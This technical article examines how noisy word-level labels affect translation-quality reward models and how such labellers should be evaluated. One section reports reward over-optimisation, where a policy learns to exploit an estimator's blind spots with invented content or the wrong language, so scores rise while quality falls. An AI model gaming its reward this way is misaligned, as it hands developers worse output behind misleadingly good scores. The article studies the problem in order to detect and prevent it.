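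Error-free texts measure unnecessary editing. Suppose an editor changes a share *f* of the words in texts that several experts have checked and found correct. In ordinary output, a share *p* of the words are wrong and the editor changes a share *q* of all words. If the editor treats correct words the same way in both, the share of BAD tags that fall on correct words is

f(1 − p) / q.

For example, if *f* is 5 per cent, *p* is 10 per cent and *q* is 15 per cent, the result is 0.05 × 0.9 / 0.15, or 30 per cent. The true figure may be higher, because correcting an error often involves changing correct words around it. The texts also need to look like the rest of the work, since an editor who suspects a test may change less.

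An unrelated judge can help to separate real improvement from a shared style. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, hiding the models' names removed only about 8 per cent of the bias, presumably because judges respond to the writing itself. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) has judges from every model family rate answers from every family, though no judge rates its own answers. This separates general differences in quality from a judge's preference for models in its own family. The paper also cites evidence that judges favour models that behave like them, so choosing a judge from another company doesn't guarantee independence. Human judges, or tests with a definite right answer, provide a check that doesn't depend on any model's preferences.

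## What do noisy labels do to a model trained on them?

Checks like these find biased labels but don't remove all of them, so some wrong labels will reach the model. The harm depends on how many there are and, even more, on whether they follow a pattern. With enough data, random mistakes largely average out, but if an editor always changes the same acceptable word, the model learns to avoid it.

### Two error rates

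Let *a* be the chance that an acceptable token gets a BAD tag, and *b* the chance that a wrong token gets an OK tag. If a share *p* of the tokens are wrong, the share with BAD tags is

q = a(1 − p) + (1 − b)p.

In the German part of HJQE, translators marked 9.6 per cent of the words as wrong, while the tags derived from edits marked 28.2 per cent as BAD. These figures give *p* and *q* but not *b*, so the table covers two possible values of *b*.

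| Per 1,000 tokens, 96 of them wrong | b = 0 | b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| BAD tags on wrong tokens | 96 | 77 |
| BAD tags on acceptable tokens | 186 | 205 |
| OK tags on wrong tokens | 0 | 19 |
| Error rate *a* | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Share of BAD tags on acceptable tokens | 66% | 73% |

If *b* is zero, every wrong token gets a penalty, but only about a fifth of the acceptable ones do. Acceptable tokens still get two-thirds of all penalties because they outnumber wrong ones by more than nine to one. If *b* is 0.2, 19 wrong tokens get no penalty. The total number of BAD tags is the same, so 19 more acceptable tokens must have one.

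### Random mistakes

Suppose a BAD tag carries a penalty of 1 and an OK tag carries none. The average penalty is then 1 − *b* for a wrong token and *a* for an acceptable one, so wrong tokens get the larger penalty on average whenever *a* + *b* is below 1. In the second column of the table, the averages are 0.80 for wrong tokens and 0.23 for acceptable ones.

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, show how to correct for such noise when training a model to sort examples into two classes. They assume that mistakes depend only on the true class, which here means that every acceptable token is equally likely to get a BAD tag. Applied to the penalty, their correction is

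corrected penalty = (tag − a) / (1 − a − b),

where the tag is 1 for BAD and 0 for OK. The corrected penalty averages exactly 1 for wrong tokens and 0 for acceptable ones. When *b* is 0.2, a BAD tag becomes a penalty of 1.35 and an OK tag becomes a reward of 0.40. An acceptable token gets the penalty 23 per cent of the time and the reward 77 per cent of the time, and the two cancel out.

Without the correction, each acceptable token receives an average penalty of 0.23. In reinforcement learning, this has little effect on the choice between two acceptable words for the same position, since both receive the penalty. But a longer answer receives it more often, so false BAD labels could teach a model to write less. In *TLCR*, answers got shorter when training used only the negative rewards.

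The correction removes the bias from the average but makes individual labels noisier. Natarajan and colleagues prove a bound on the error whose main term grows in proportion to 1/(1 − a − b). That term usually shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so keeping it as small as it would be with clean labels takes about 1.6 times as much data in the first column of the table and three times as much in the second. In a test on artificial data, their methods classified more than 88 per cent of examples correctly even when 40 per cent of the training labels were wrong.

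Random noise mainly shifts the threshold at which a word-level tagger flags a word. An ideal tagger trained on clean labels flags a word when the chance of an error is above 50 per cent. With noisy labels, the threshold becomes (0.5 − *a*)/(1 − *a* − *b*), which is 37 per cent if *b* is zero and 48 per cent if *b* is 0.2, but the tagger still ranks the words in the same order. Natarajan and colleagues also show that weighting mistakes on BAD and OK tags unequally in training can undo the shift. If *b* is zero, a mistake on a BAD tag should count about two-thirds as much as a mistake on an OK tag.

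Similar results now exist for language models trained on problems that a program can check, such as mathematics. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, prove that under a simplified model of this training, a faulty checker mostly slows learning as long as 1 − a − b is positive. Cai, Wang and Liu (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive a correction that makes the reward right on average. *Noise-corrected GRPO* estimates the error rates and then corrects for them.

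Experimental results have been worse than the theory predicts. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* deliberately added false rewards while training two small models on school mathematics. The models still did worse than with clean rewards even after a large increase in computation, which suggests that the noise did more than slow learning. All four papers study a single reward for a whole answer, and none tests the correction on token labels made from edits.

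### Mistakes with a pattern

An editor's taste can violate the correction's assumption that *a* is the same for every acceptable word. Suppose an editor always replaces "purchase" with "buy". Then *a* is 1 for "purchase", even if it averages 0.21 over all acceptable words. A correction that uses this average, with *b* at zero, leaves the full penalty on "purchase" every time and gives a small reward to acceptable words that the editor never changes. More text from the same editor would not reduce this penalty, only make it more certain.

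The edit-derived tags in HJQE seem to have noise of this kind. The earlier comparison of the Chinese tags with the translators' marks implies that, if the false BADs had fallen at random on acceptable words, no tagger could have scored an MCC above 0.41 against the tags, even one that identified every real error. Yang and colleagues' tagger scored 0.468. The 0.41 limit assumes that the test sentences had about the same shares of errors and BAD tags as the training sentences, but the simplest explanation is that the tagger had learned some of the editors' habits.

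*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) extends the correction to noise that varies from one example to the next. To use it here, a developer would need separate error rates for every word, such as "purchase", in each context. People would have to judge many words directly to estimate those rates, and their judgments would probably be better training labels than the corrected tags.

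*Delay, Plateau, Or Collapse* studied systematic errors in rewards for arithmetic. Rejecting some correct answers had an effect similar to that of random noise, but accepting wrong ones did not. The first result gives only limited reassurance about false BADs. A model that learns which correct answers an arithmetic checker accepts still answers correctly, but a model that learns from false BADs to avoid "purchase" has taken on somebody's style, and a test of correctness wouldn't reveal it.

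### Marks or corrections?

Kreutzer and colleagues trained a general English–German translation system on the human marks and corrections from their annotation study, about 1,000 sentences of each, to adapt it to TED talks. Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it.

Training on the marks gave unmarked words a weight of 0.5, which raised their probability, and marked words a weight of −0.5, which lowered it. The positive weight on unmarked words offers some protection against false marks. If annotators wrongly mark 21 per cent of acceptable words, the average weight on an acceptable word is still 0.29, whereas it would be −0.10 if unmarked words had a weight of zero. However, the positive weight also raises the probability of any error the annotators missed.

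The table gives TER against independent translations, where lower is better.

| Training signal | TER |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 58.6 |
| All corrections | 57.4 |
| A fifth of the corrections, costing about as much as the marks | 57.9 |
| Marks, with weights of 0.5 and −0.5 | 57.4 |
| Marks, with marked words ignored | 57.5 |
| Marks, turned into one weight per sentence | 57.6 |
| Random marks | 58.1 |

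Training on marks matched training on corrections with a fifth of the annotation time, and did better when the annotation time was equal. Three bilingual raters found less difference from the unadapted system than these scores might suggest. They judged 64 per cent of the mark-trained system's translations and 65 per cent of the correction-trained system's to be at least as good as the unadapted system's. The correction-trained system had more translations that were strictly better, at 49 per cent compared with 43 per cent for the mark-trained system.

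The last two rows of the table matter more for dense rewards. Random marks contain no information about errors, yet they produced 0.5 of the 1.2-point gain, perhaps because any further training on TED talks helps a little. Giving every word in a sentence the same weight produced 1.0 of the 1.2 points, so knowing which words were wrong added only about 0.2. Unlike marks, corrections could also teach the model errors that they left in place. When the system turned the software name "cadnano" into "Caboano", the corrected sentence kept the wrong name, and training treated that sentence as a correct translation.

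The reliability of human feedback still matters. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018) concludes that more reliable ratings of whole translations lead to better reward estimates, which lead to better translations.

### Rewards that depend on severity

Since human marks are expensive, Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, took token rewards from xCOMET, an automatic error detector. It finds spans in each new translation and rates them minor, major or critical, and a fixed scheme turns each rating into a number. They tried five schemes on English–French, starting from a fine-tuned system with a COMET score of 86.01:

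| Scheme | Correct | Minor | Major | Critical | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 85.87 |
| MQM weights | 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 | 85.97 |
| MQM weights, reversed | 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 82.20 |
| Small steps, positive | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 87.17 |
| Small steps, negative | −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 | 85.90 |

The binary scheme, the closest to OK and BAD tags, did slightly worse than no token rewards. Ramos and colleagues attribute the fourth scheme's success to its gradual steps. But the fifth scheme has equally gradual steps and gained nothing, and the third, like the fourth, is never negative and did much worse than the others. Only the combination of gradual steps and rewards that are never negative worked, in a single comparison on one language pair, so the result doesn't show that the binary labels fell short because they lacked severity. The scale of the rewards clearly matters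 a great deal, even when the same detector finds the errors.

With the fourth scheme, token rewards beat sentence rewards on most automatic measures. One exception was ChrF, which fell by more than six points for both English–French and French–English. On 200 fairly short English–German translations, two professional translators rated the two kinds of reward similarly, giving token rewards 66.9 and 56.1 and sentence rewards 66.8 and 57.6. On a second set that included passages of up to 1,000 characters, token rewards led by 2.3 points out of 100. The gap was wider for longer passages, where credit assignment is hardest and precise labels can therefore help most.

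### When a model exploits the labeller's mistakes

The error rates *a* and *b* apply to a particular set of texts. In reinforcement learning, the policy keeps generating new texts, and training favours those that score well. If the labeller overlooks a certain kind of error, answers with that error score well and become more common. An error rate measured before training can therefore be far below the labeller's actual error rate by the end of training.

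He, Wang and colleagues (2024) saw this happen when they used a quality estimation model as the reward in *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*. For each source sentence, the system generated eight translations, the estimator scored them, and the system trained on the one with the highest score. The estimator sometimes scored badly wrong translations above correct ones. It gave 2.84 to a correct translation, "The rule of drinking Red Label Whisky:", and 5.60 to a version that continued with five invented rules about responsible drinking. A version in German instead of English got 4.58.

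Such translations were rare at first but became more frequent late in training. Rewards kept rising while quality, as measured by a separate model called BLEURT, began to fall. This is over-optimisation, and it occurred in three of the four settings that He and colleagues plot for this estimator. In the worst case, BLEURT fell from 59.4 to 41.4 while COMET rose from 71.2 to 73.6. COMET is closely related to the estimator and probably misses some of the same errors, so a developer who had checked only COMET would have reported an improvement.

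To fix this, He and colleagues excluded any translation that was in the wrong language or whose length was out of proportion to the source. BLEURT then rose to 65.9 in the setting where it had collapsed. For translation between English and Chinese, professional translators judged the trained system's output at least as good as the original system's in 92.5 per cent of cases in one direction and 87.3 per cent in the other. The rules catch only errors that a program can recognise, so fluent translations with invented content can still pass.

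Methods that train on a fixed set of edited answers, such as FIGA, are less exposed to this problem because they never score the policy's new answers. TLCR and RLMEC score new answers with a learned model, so their developers need to recheck that model's error rates on answers the policy produces late in training.

### Labels without annotators

If human marks are noisy, a model's own marks might be good enough to replace them. Lyu, Song and Qu (2026) tested this in *Is Human Annotation Necessary?* with Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open model. The model marked the errors in each translation 256 times. A program selected the set of marks that agreed best with the other 255 on average, the model trained on the selected sets, and the process repeated. For comparison, they trained the same model on human MQM marks for the same translations. The table shows how well the two resulting models agreed with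 human MQM marks on new translations when both were trained with ordinary fine-tuning.

| Training labels | Ranking systems | Ranking translations | Marking spans (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.851 | 0.518 | 0.396 |
| Human marks | 0.826 | 0.571 | 0.454 |
| Own marks, one round | 0.851 | 0.578 | 0.497 |
| Own marks, two rounds | 0.862 | 0.564 | 0.560 |
| Own marks, three rounds | 0.857 | 0.530 | 0.577 |

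After two rounds, the self-trained model ranked systems and marked spans better than the one trained on human marks, and ranked individual translations about as well. In the third round it got worse at both kinds of ranking. By then its 256 attempts were so similar that comparing them revealed little.

Human labels may have done worse partly because annotators miss many errors, as their own later reviews showed. Suppose they miss 40 per cent of errors and never mark an acceptable word. The threshold formula then gives 0.5/0.6, so an ideal tagger trained on their marks would flag a word only when the chance of an error was above 83 per cent. It would mark less than the annotators did. Consistent with this, the model trained on human marks marked about 17,200 spans in the test data, where people had marked 24,500. A self-trained version marked about 35,600.

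This is evidence against training on one person's marks as if they were the truth. It is weaker evidence against using people at all, because the comparison between models still relied on human marks. Selecting the most typical of 256 attempts removes only the mistakes that vary between attempts.

Lyu and colleagues tested one base model on one year's data. They selected the labels with a measure of span overlap, and used the same measure as their main test of how well the models marked spans. Training all the models in the study took about ten weeks on 48 high-end processors.

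### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

The evidence best supports leaving out doubtful tokens. In FIGA, penalizing every removed token did harm, but penalizing only those the model had been fairly confident about helped. *Learning from others' mistakes* (Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues, 2024) gives a more detailed test, in which small translation models were trained on about 28,000 English–German and 31,000 Chinese–English translations with human MQM marks, adding one step at a time. The scores are from MetricX, an automatic measure of errors where lower is better.

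| Training | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
| None on the marked data | 4.20 | 4.94 |
| Imitate every token | 3.57 | 4.25 |
| Leave out marked tokens | 3.49 | 4.12 |
| Also penalise marked spans | 3.33 | 4.09 |
| Also leave out unmarked tokens after the first error | 2.94 | 4.09 |

The last step had by far the largest effect of the three on the German scores and almost none on the Chinese–English ones. Zhang and colleagues do not explain the difference. The argument for the step is that the words after an error continue a text that the model should not have written. Marked spans after the first error still counted. A developer working with edits could exclude those too, which would have spared the true sentence about iron in the answer about the Earth's crust but would also discard real errors.

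Penalising a span as a unit has modest support, from the fourth row of the table. Instead of treating each marked token separately, Zhang and colleagues use the loss

loss = −w · log(1 − p_span),

where p_span is the probability of the whole span and *w* is its severity weight. Take the word "disguise", wrongly used and split into "dis" and "guise". Suppose the model gave "dis" a probability of 0.2 and then, having written it, gave "guise" 0.99. Only "dis" was a poor choice. A separate penalty of −log(1 − p) on each token would push the model's score for "guise" down five times as hard as its score for "dis". The span version pushes "dis" down 80 times as hard as "guise". This could help with edit-derived labels too, since an edit often replaces a phrase in which only one token was at fault.

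The form of the penalty also matters. Unlike FIGA's penalty, the span loss shrinks as the text it penalises becomes less likely. When Zhang and colleagues replaced their span loss with a FIGA-style loss, the German score worsened from 2.94 to 3.48 and the Chinese–English score from 4.09 to 4.73. Some of the damage that researchers blame on noisy labels may therefore come from the loss function.

There is less evidence for weighting rewards by confidence. *TLCR* scored slightly higher with continuous rewards than with rounded ones. Weighting should help with random noise, because a token that editors change inconsistently gets a reward near zero. It doesn't help with "purchase", which gets one of the largest penalties because the editor changes it every time.

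Support for mixing token rewards with a score for the whole output is mainly indirect, and none of these experiments varies the balance between the two. RLMEC uses the final result to limit its token rewards, but its token-level part added little. Nikulkov tied the score at every token to the final score. Halfway through a pair of answers, the largest of the resulting reward models picked the better one 88.9 per cent of the time, compared with 60.1 per cent for a standard reward model of the same size, but this gain didn't carry over to the trained language model. Nikulkov also suggests that rewards for single tokens may be too noisy to use and that adding them up over a sentence or a step would help. Adding them up can cancel out independent mistakes, but not the false BAD tags that all the words in a phrase get when an editor moves it.

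A whole-output score is a useful safeguard only if it is right more often than the token labels and makes different errors. Such a score can also fail badly, as He and colleagues' estimator did. Combining a GPT-4 score with labels from GPT-4's edits could reinforce the same preferences.

A model can also use the marks without being trained on them. Berger and colleagues put human error marks into the prompt and asked a model to correct its own translation. Llama 13B, a small open model, changed 15 per cent of the marked words, up from 7 per cent when it wasn't shown the marks. In a sample of 100 sentences, the share of these changes that were correct rose from 32 to 67 per cent. GPT-3.5 changed most of the marked words even without seeing the marks, but it changed fewer unmarked words when it was shown them. Using the marks only in a prompt also limits the harm from a false mark to one translation,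 whereas training on it can affect every translation the model writes afterwards.

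## How should a word-level labeller be tested?

A developer can put a labeller's marks in a prompt or train a model on them, and either way the result depends on how good the marks are. Accuracy, the obvious measure, is nearly useless because most words in a decent translation are right.

Suppose a text has 100 words and 10 of them are BAD. A labeller that tags every word OK is 90 per cent accurate but finds none of the BAD words. Another labeller tags 10 words BAD and is right about 5 of them, so it has 5 hits, 5 false alarms and 5 misses. Its accuracy is also 90 per cent, from the 5 hits and the 85 words it correctly tagged OK.

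### Scores for rare errors

WMT has used three scores that avoid this problem to different degrees. The first is F1 on BAD:

F1 on BAD = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

The second labeller gets 10/20, or 0.50, and the first gets zero. This score ignores the 85 correct OK tags. The F1 product includes them by multiplying F1 on BAD by the same score for OK. F1 on OK is 170/180, or 0.94, so the product is 0.47. MCC combines all four counts in one formula:

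MCC = (hits × correct OKs − false alarms × misses) / √[(hits + false alarms)(hits + misses)(correct OKs + false alarms)(correct OKs + misses)].

For the second labeller this is (5 × 85 − 5 × 5)/√(10 × 10 × 90 × 90) = 400/900, or 0.44. The three scores are close for this labeller, but they treat labellers that know nothing differently:

| Labeller | Accuracy | F1 on BAD | F1 product | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
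| Tags every word OK | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tags every word BAD | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| Tags half the words BAD at random | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 5 hits, 5 false alarms, 5 misses | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.44 |

(For the first two rows the MCC formula gives 0/0, which by convention counts as zero.)

In its early years WMT ranked word-level systems mainly by F1 on BAD. It moved to the F1 product in 2016 and to MCC in 2020. Both changes make sense arithmetically. F1 on BAD rewards a labeller for tagging too many words BAD when BAD is common. Editors changed 54 per cent of the words in the Chinese training data behind HJQE, so a labeller that tagged every word BAD would have an F1 of 0.70 there. Its F1 product would be zero, but random tags have a product above zero, by an amount that depends on how common BAD is. The random labeller in the table would score 0.25 instead of 0.11 if half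 the words were BAD. A product of 0.30 could therefore be well above chance for one language pair and close to chance for another. MCC avoids this problem because random tags average about zero in both cases.

MCC still depends on how rare errors are. If the second labeller still finds half of the errors and wrongly tags one acceptable word in 18, but the translations improve until only one word in 100 is wrong, it will have 5 hits, 5 misses and 55 false alarms in 1,000 words. Its MCC falls from 0.44 to 0.19 even though the labeller is no worse, and only one BAD tag in 12 is on a real error, down from one in two. Successful reinforcement learning would have the same effect, because the policy makes fewer mistakes as it trains. A developer who records the hit rate and the false alarm rate as well as MCC can work out in advance when most of the penalties will start to fall on good tokens.

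Many labellers give each word or segment a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which that score counts as an error. This choice can matter a lot in WMT's 2026 task of finding error-free segments, which ranks entries by MCC. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) describe an entry in which GPT-5.4 scores each segment without marking errors, and a threshold turns the score into a yes or no. They compared prompts and models using ROC curves, which plot the hit rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty segment scores worse than a randomly chosen good one.

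Two of their example systems had similar areas, but one reached a slightly higher MCC at its best threshold, while the other kept most of its MCC over a wider range of thresholds. Garland and Berger looked for the second kind of system because the 2026 labels came from a new annotation method, so the best threshold on older data might be slightly off. A reward model trained on one editor's changes and used on new kinds of answers carries the same risk. Its developer should fix the threshold on separate data before the test and check how quickly the score drops on either side of it.

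### When do two spans match?

Counting hits is simple when every word has a tag. With error spans, the labeller and the annotator may mark the same problem but disagree about where it begins. Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza (2026), in *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, compare the usual ways of handling this. Each method pairs the labeller's spans with the annotator's, using each span at most once and choosing the pairs that give the highest F1. The methods differ in what counts as a match:

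- Under exact match, both ends of the two spans must agree.
- Under any-overlap matching, one shared character is enough.
- Under partial credit, a pair earns credit for the share of characters that overlap.

In the sentence "he put the keys in the table yesterday evening", an annotator might mark only "in", while the labeller marks "in the table" and "yesterday evening". Precision is the share of the labeller's spans that are right, and recall is the share of the annotator's spans that the labeller found.

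| Measure | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Any overlap | 0.50 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Partial credit | 0.08 | 1 | 0.15 |

The formulas for partial credit are

precision = Σ (shared characters / length of the labeller's span) / number of the labeller's spans,

recall = Σ (shared characters / length of the annotator's span) / number of the annotator's spans,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

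Each sum runs over the matched pairs. "In the table" has 12 characters and shares two of them with "in", so it scores 1/6. "Yesterday evening" scores 0, and the average of the two scores is 1/12, or about 0.08.

WMT's 2025 measure also gave partial credit, but it added up characters over the whole translation, so long errors counted for more than short ones. If an annotator marks a 40-character clause as awkward and the two-character word "in" as another error, a labeller that finds only the clause has a recall of 95 per cent by characters and 50 per cent by spans. Perrella and colleagues object that MQM and ESA annotators judge an error's severity without regard to its length, so a test based on their marks should count each error equally.

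That is a good argument when the question is how many errors a labeller finds. It is less decisive for dense rewards, because a span of ten tokens produces ten penalties. Counting by tokens then measures how much of the training signal lands in the right place. A developer could reasonably report both measures.

Testers also have to decide how to combine the results for many translations. They can calculate F1 for each translation and take the average, or pool the spans from all the translations and calculate F1 once. The choice matters because many translations have no marked errors. The share ranged from 18.9 to 77 per cent in the MQM test sets that Perrella and colleagues examined. On a translation without errors, a labeller gets an F1 of 1 if it marks nothing and 0 if it marks anything. On the test set with the highest share, a labeller that never marked an error would therefore score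 0.77 with averaging and zero with pooling.

### Damaging labellers on purpose

It is hard to prove that one of these measures is better than another, because nobody knows the true ranking of the labellers. Perrella and colleagues therefore had four language models mark errors in MQM test sets from 2022 to 2024, then damaged the marks in known ways to create worse labellers. A damaged labeller should rank below the original, so a measure that ranks it higher has a fault.

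One experiment lengthened every span at both ends. Under exact match, scores dropped to almost zero after a few extra characters. Scores also fell under partial credit, as they should. Under any-overlap matching, scores rose because a longer span is more likely to touch an error. With this method, a labeller that marks a whole translation as one span gets a perfect score for any translation with exactly one error.

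In the other experiment, they deleted some of the marks at random. Pooled scores fell as they deleted more, but scores averaged per translation rose. The rise was larger when they instead deleted the mark from every translation in which the labeller had marked only one error. Averaging per translation therefore gave labellers higher scores just for marking fewer errors.

The same problem affects real systems. Perrella and colleagues re-ranked 13 labellers on the MQM-labelled part of WMT's 2025 data, which covers English–Korean and Japanese–Chinese. They ran some of the language models themselves, including Qwen3 and Claude. The table shows six of the 13 labellers, scored with partial credit. Precision, recall and F1 are pooled and out of 100.

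| Labeller | Precision | Recall | F1 | Rank, pooled | Rank, averaged per translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235b | 17.4 | 31.5 | 22.4 | 1 | 10 |
| GemSpanEval-QE | 16.3 | 28.6 | 20.6 | 2 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21.5 | 18.6 | 19.9 | 3 | 7 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 16.4 | 21.4 | 18.3 | 5 | 11 |
| AIP, second entry | 37.3 | 12.0 | 18.2 | 6 | 3 |
| AutoLQA41 | 24.4 | 5.8 | 9.3 | 13 | 1 |

AutoLQA41 ranks last or first depending on how scores are averaged. With a recall of 5.8, it marks so little that it misses most errors but does very well on translations without any. The choice of matching rule can matter nearly as much. With pooling in all three cases, the second AIP entry ranks first under exact match, sixth with partial credit and twelfth under the measure WMT used that year.

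Perrella and colleagues recommend giving partial credit and pooling results across translations. They note that WMT's span measures in 2019 and 2020 instead scored each translation separately and averaged the scores, which favours labellers that mark too little. They also note that the 2025 findings reported results both ways.

WMT (2026) adopted their measure for its error-span task and added severity weights of 1 for a major error and 0.25 for a minor one. If a labeller marks two spans, one exactly right and the other a false alarm, precision depends on which is major. It is 1/1.25, or 0.80, when the correct span is major and the false alarm minor, and 0.25/1.25, or 0.20, when the severities are swapped. A marked span that matches a reference span but has a different severity gets reduced credit. The weighted measure suits a reward that penalises major errors more heavily, while the unweighted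 version suits one that penalises all errors equally.

### How good are current labellers?

Lavie and colleagues concluded from WMT's 2025 results that finding errors accurately, and balancing precision against recall, remained persistent difficulties. An F1 of 22.4 for the best labeller in the re-ranking seems to confirm this, but 100 is not a realistic target. On four older test sets, where three people had marked each translation, Perrella and colleagues scored people in the same way as the models:

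| Labeller | English–German, 2022 | English–Chinese, 2022 | English–German, 2023 | Chinese–English, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First human set | 43.6 | 27.5 | 36.7 | 39.8 |
| Second human set | 41.3 | 30.0 | 38.2 | 42.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.1 | 26.5 | 32.4 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3 235b | 29.4 | 29.9 | 30.8 | 39.8 |

Each human set combines the work of several annotators. Human annotators clearly outperformed the models in English–German. In each of the other two language pairs, the best model performed about as well as the humans, and one human set scored below a model.

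The difference between 22.4 and these human scores does not measure the gap between machines and people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored between 26.5 and 40.0 on the older sets but 19.9 on the 2025 data, so the newer data must be harder or its labels less predictable. No human score can be calculated for the 2025 MQM data because each translation has only one annotation.

In earlier work on the same test sets, automatic systems matched or beat people at scoring whole translations. Perrella and colleagues suggest that the results differ because a labeller can miss one major error, invent another elsewhere, and still give the translation the correct total penalty. A high correlation with human scores is therefore poor evidence that a labeller can supply token-level rewards, which depend on where the errors are.

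Rankings of translation systems are even less sensitive to the labels within a translation. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) describes a labeller that prompts one model separately for accuracy, fluency and consistency. Leaving out the consistency pass changed the scores of 10.1 per cent of items but did not change the ranking of the translation systems.

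### Which people, and whose labels?

The people in the comparison matter as much as the machines. *Beyond Prompts* tested its labellers on 600 English–Russian translations that three professional linguists had each marked independently. *Beyond Prompts* reports these F1 scores out of 100 against the experts' marks:

| Labeller | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three language models combined | 45.8 | 60.3 | 52.1 |
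| Another expert | 44.3 | 46.8 | 45.5 |
| Fluent speakers without translation training, seeing one translation at a time | 46.4 | 31.8 | 37.7 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 36.4 | 18.3 | 24.3 |
| WMT's own annotators | 61.9 | 12.3 | 20.6 |

If WMT's annotators were the human baseline, even xCOMET-XXL, an older detector, would count as better than people. The combined labeller, which merges the reports of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also beats the experts under any-overlap matching with pooling. *Beyond Prompts* says it uses any-overlap matching because its main question is whether a labeller finds where an error is, and it treats partial credit as an additional check. Partial credit would be more relevant for rewards, which penalise every token in a span.

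The lead over people also depends on the labels. The same combined system, with no changes, went on to five other language pairs:

| Test data | F1, second annotator | F1, combined models | Precision, combined models | Recall, combined models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English, MQM | 42.9 | 49.9 | 48.4 | 51.7 |
| English–German, MQM | 35.7 | 39.7 | 35.5 | 45.2 |
| Czech–German, ESA | 27.2 | 30.4 | 22.9 | 45.3 |
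| English–Chinese, ESA | 16.7 | 16.1 | 9.2 | 64.5 |
| English–Italian, ESA | 22.6 | 18.2 | 10.5 | 70.1 |

In English–Italian, the system found 70 per cent of the annotator's errors, but about nine in ten of its marks matched none of the annotator's. Those marks could be false alarms or errors that the annotator missed. WMT's annotators missed most of the errors that experts found in the Russian data, so the second explanation is at least plausible. The scores don't show which is right, so an expert would have to check a sample of the unmatched marks, without knowing their source, and count how many were real errors.

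Perrella and colleagues found a similar pattern among the 2025 entries. Average precision was 21.6 against MQM labels and 10.2 against ESA labels, while average recall was slightly higher against ESA. They note that the two sets cover different languages, but also that ESA annotators tend to mark fewer errors. A developer who tests a reward model on one sparse set of labels may reject it for flagging real errors that the annotators left unmarked.

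Repeated annotations can mislead in the other direction. On major errors in the 2025 ESA data, the four language models that Almaghout and colleagues tested agreed with human annotators at an F1 of only 0.21 or 0.22, compared with 0.32 between humans. However, Perrella and colleagues left this data out of their own human comparison because the repeated annotations aren't guaranteed to come from different people. If some annotators marked the same translation twice, the 0.32 partly measures their consistency with themselves.

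Results also depend on the prompt. In *Beyond Prompts*, GPT-5.2 scored from 27.0 to 39.3 with different prompts, so each score applies to a particular model and prompt together.

A decent human baseline for a test set is expensive but not prohibitive. *Beyond Prompts* estimates that one expert pass over 10,000 translations costs about $48,900. At that rate, 600 translations cost about $2,900 per pass, or $8,800 for three.

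The findings paper from WMT's 2026 conference is subtitled "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators", according to the reference list of *Hy-MT3* (2026), a paper on a family of translation models. That result would be useful to developers of reward models, who need labels for very large numbers of answers and can run a compact model cheaply. However, the findings cover three tasks, and a model can predict scores or recognise error-free segments well without marking spans well. The systems that WMT planned to run for comparison included two families of open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, and two closed models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra.

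### Scoring well without reading the source

A labeller can pass all of these tests without comparing the translation with its source. *Are We Estimating or Guesstimating Translation Quality?* (Sun, Guzmán and Specia, 2020) showed that quality estimators could do well on the datasets of the time when they saw only the source sentence or only the translation. Complicated source sentences are more likely to be translated poorly, and clumsy translations are more likely to be wrong, so an estimator can use either clue without checking whether the translation keeps the source's meaning. For example, "I don't speak Spanish!" is good English, and the error is visible only when the sentence is compared with the Italian source.

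Testers can find such shortcuts by training or running the labeller with part of its input removed and comparing the scores. If hiding the source makes little difference, the labeller may not be using it, or the test may contain too few errors that require the source to detect.

Some errors can be detected without the source. Kim and colleagues show their labeller the source only when it checks accuracy. They hide it during fluency checks because grammar and spelling are properties of the translation alone, and the source might distract the model. An input-ablation test is therefore easier to interpret if it reports each type of error separately. Hiding the source should make a labeller much worse at detecting a wrong language name but hardly affect its detection of a missing plural ending. A single average would hide that drop if most of the errors were grammatical.

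A word-level labeller can be tested by showing it each word of the translation without context, which amounts to using a table of how often the editor changed each word in the training data. This is more revealing than showing it only the source, because a source-only labeller has no access to the words it is tagging. The editor who always replaces "purchase" would make such a table surprisingly accurate. If the full labeller does only slightly better than the table, it has learned mainly which words the editor dislikes.

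Another test changes the source and keeps the translation. If "Non parliamo italiano" becomes "Non parliamo spagnolo", the word "Spanish" in the translation becomes correct, and a labeller that uses the source should change its tag from BAD to OK. This tests the labeller directly, whereas a high score with part of the input missing shows only that a shortcut exists.

Both tests also apply to reward models. A developer could hide the prompt, or attach the answer to a different prompt, and see which token rewards change. A false date should get the same reward each time, because it is false whatever the question was. The reward should depend heavily on the prompt when a token fails to follow the user's instruction.

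The ablated versions should also be tested on direct error annotations, because a model that has learned an editor's habits can score well on test labels from the same editor. If a word table predicts edits well but marked errors poorly, its success probably comes from the editor's taste.

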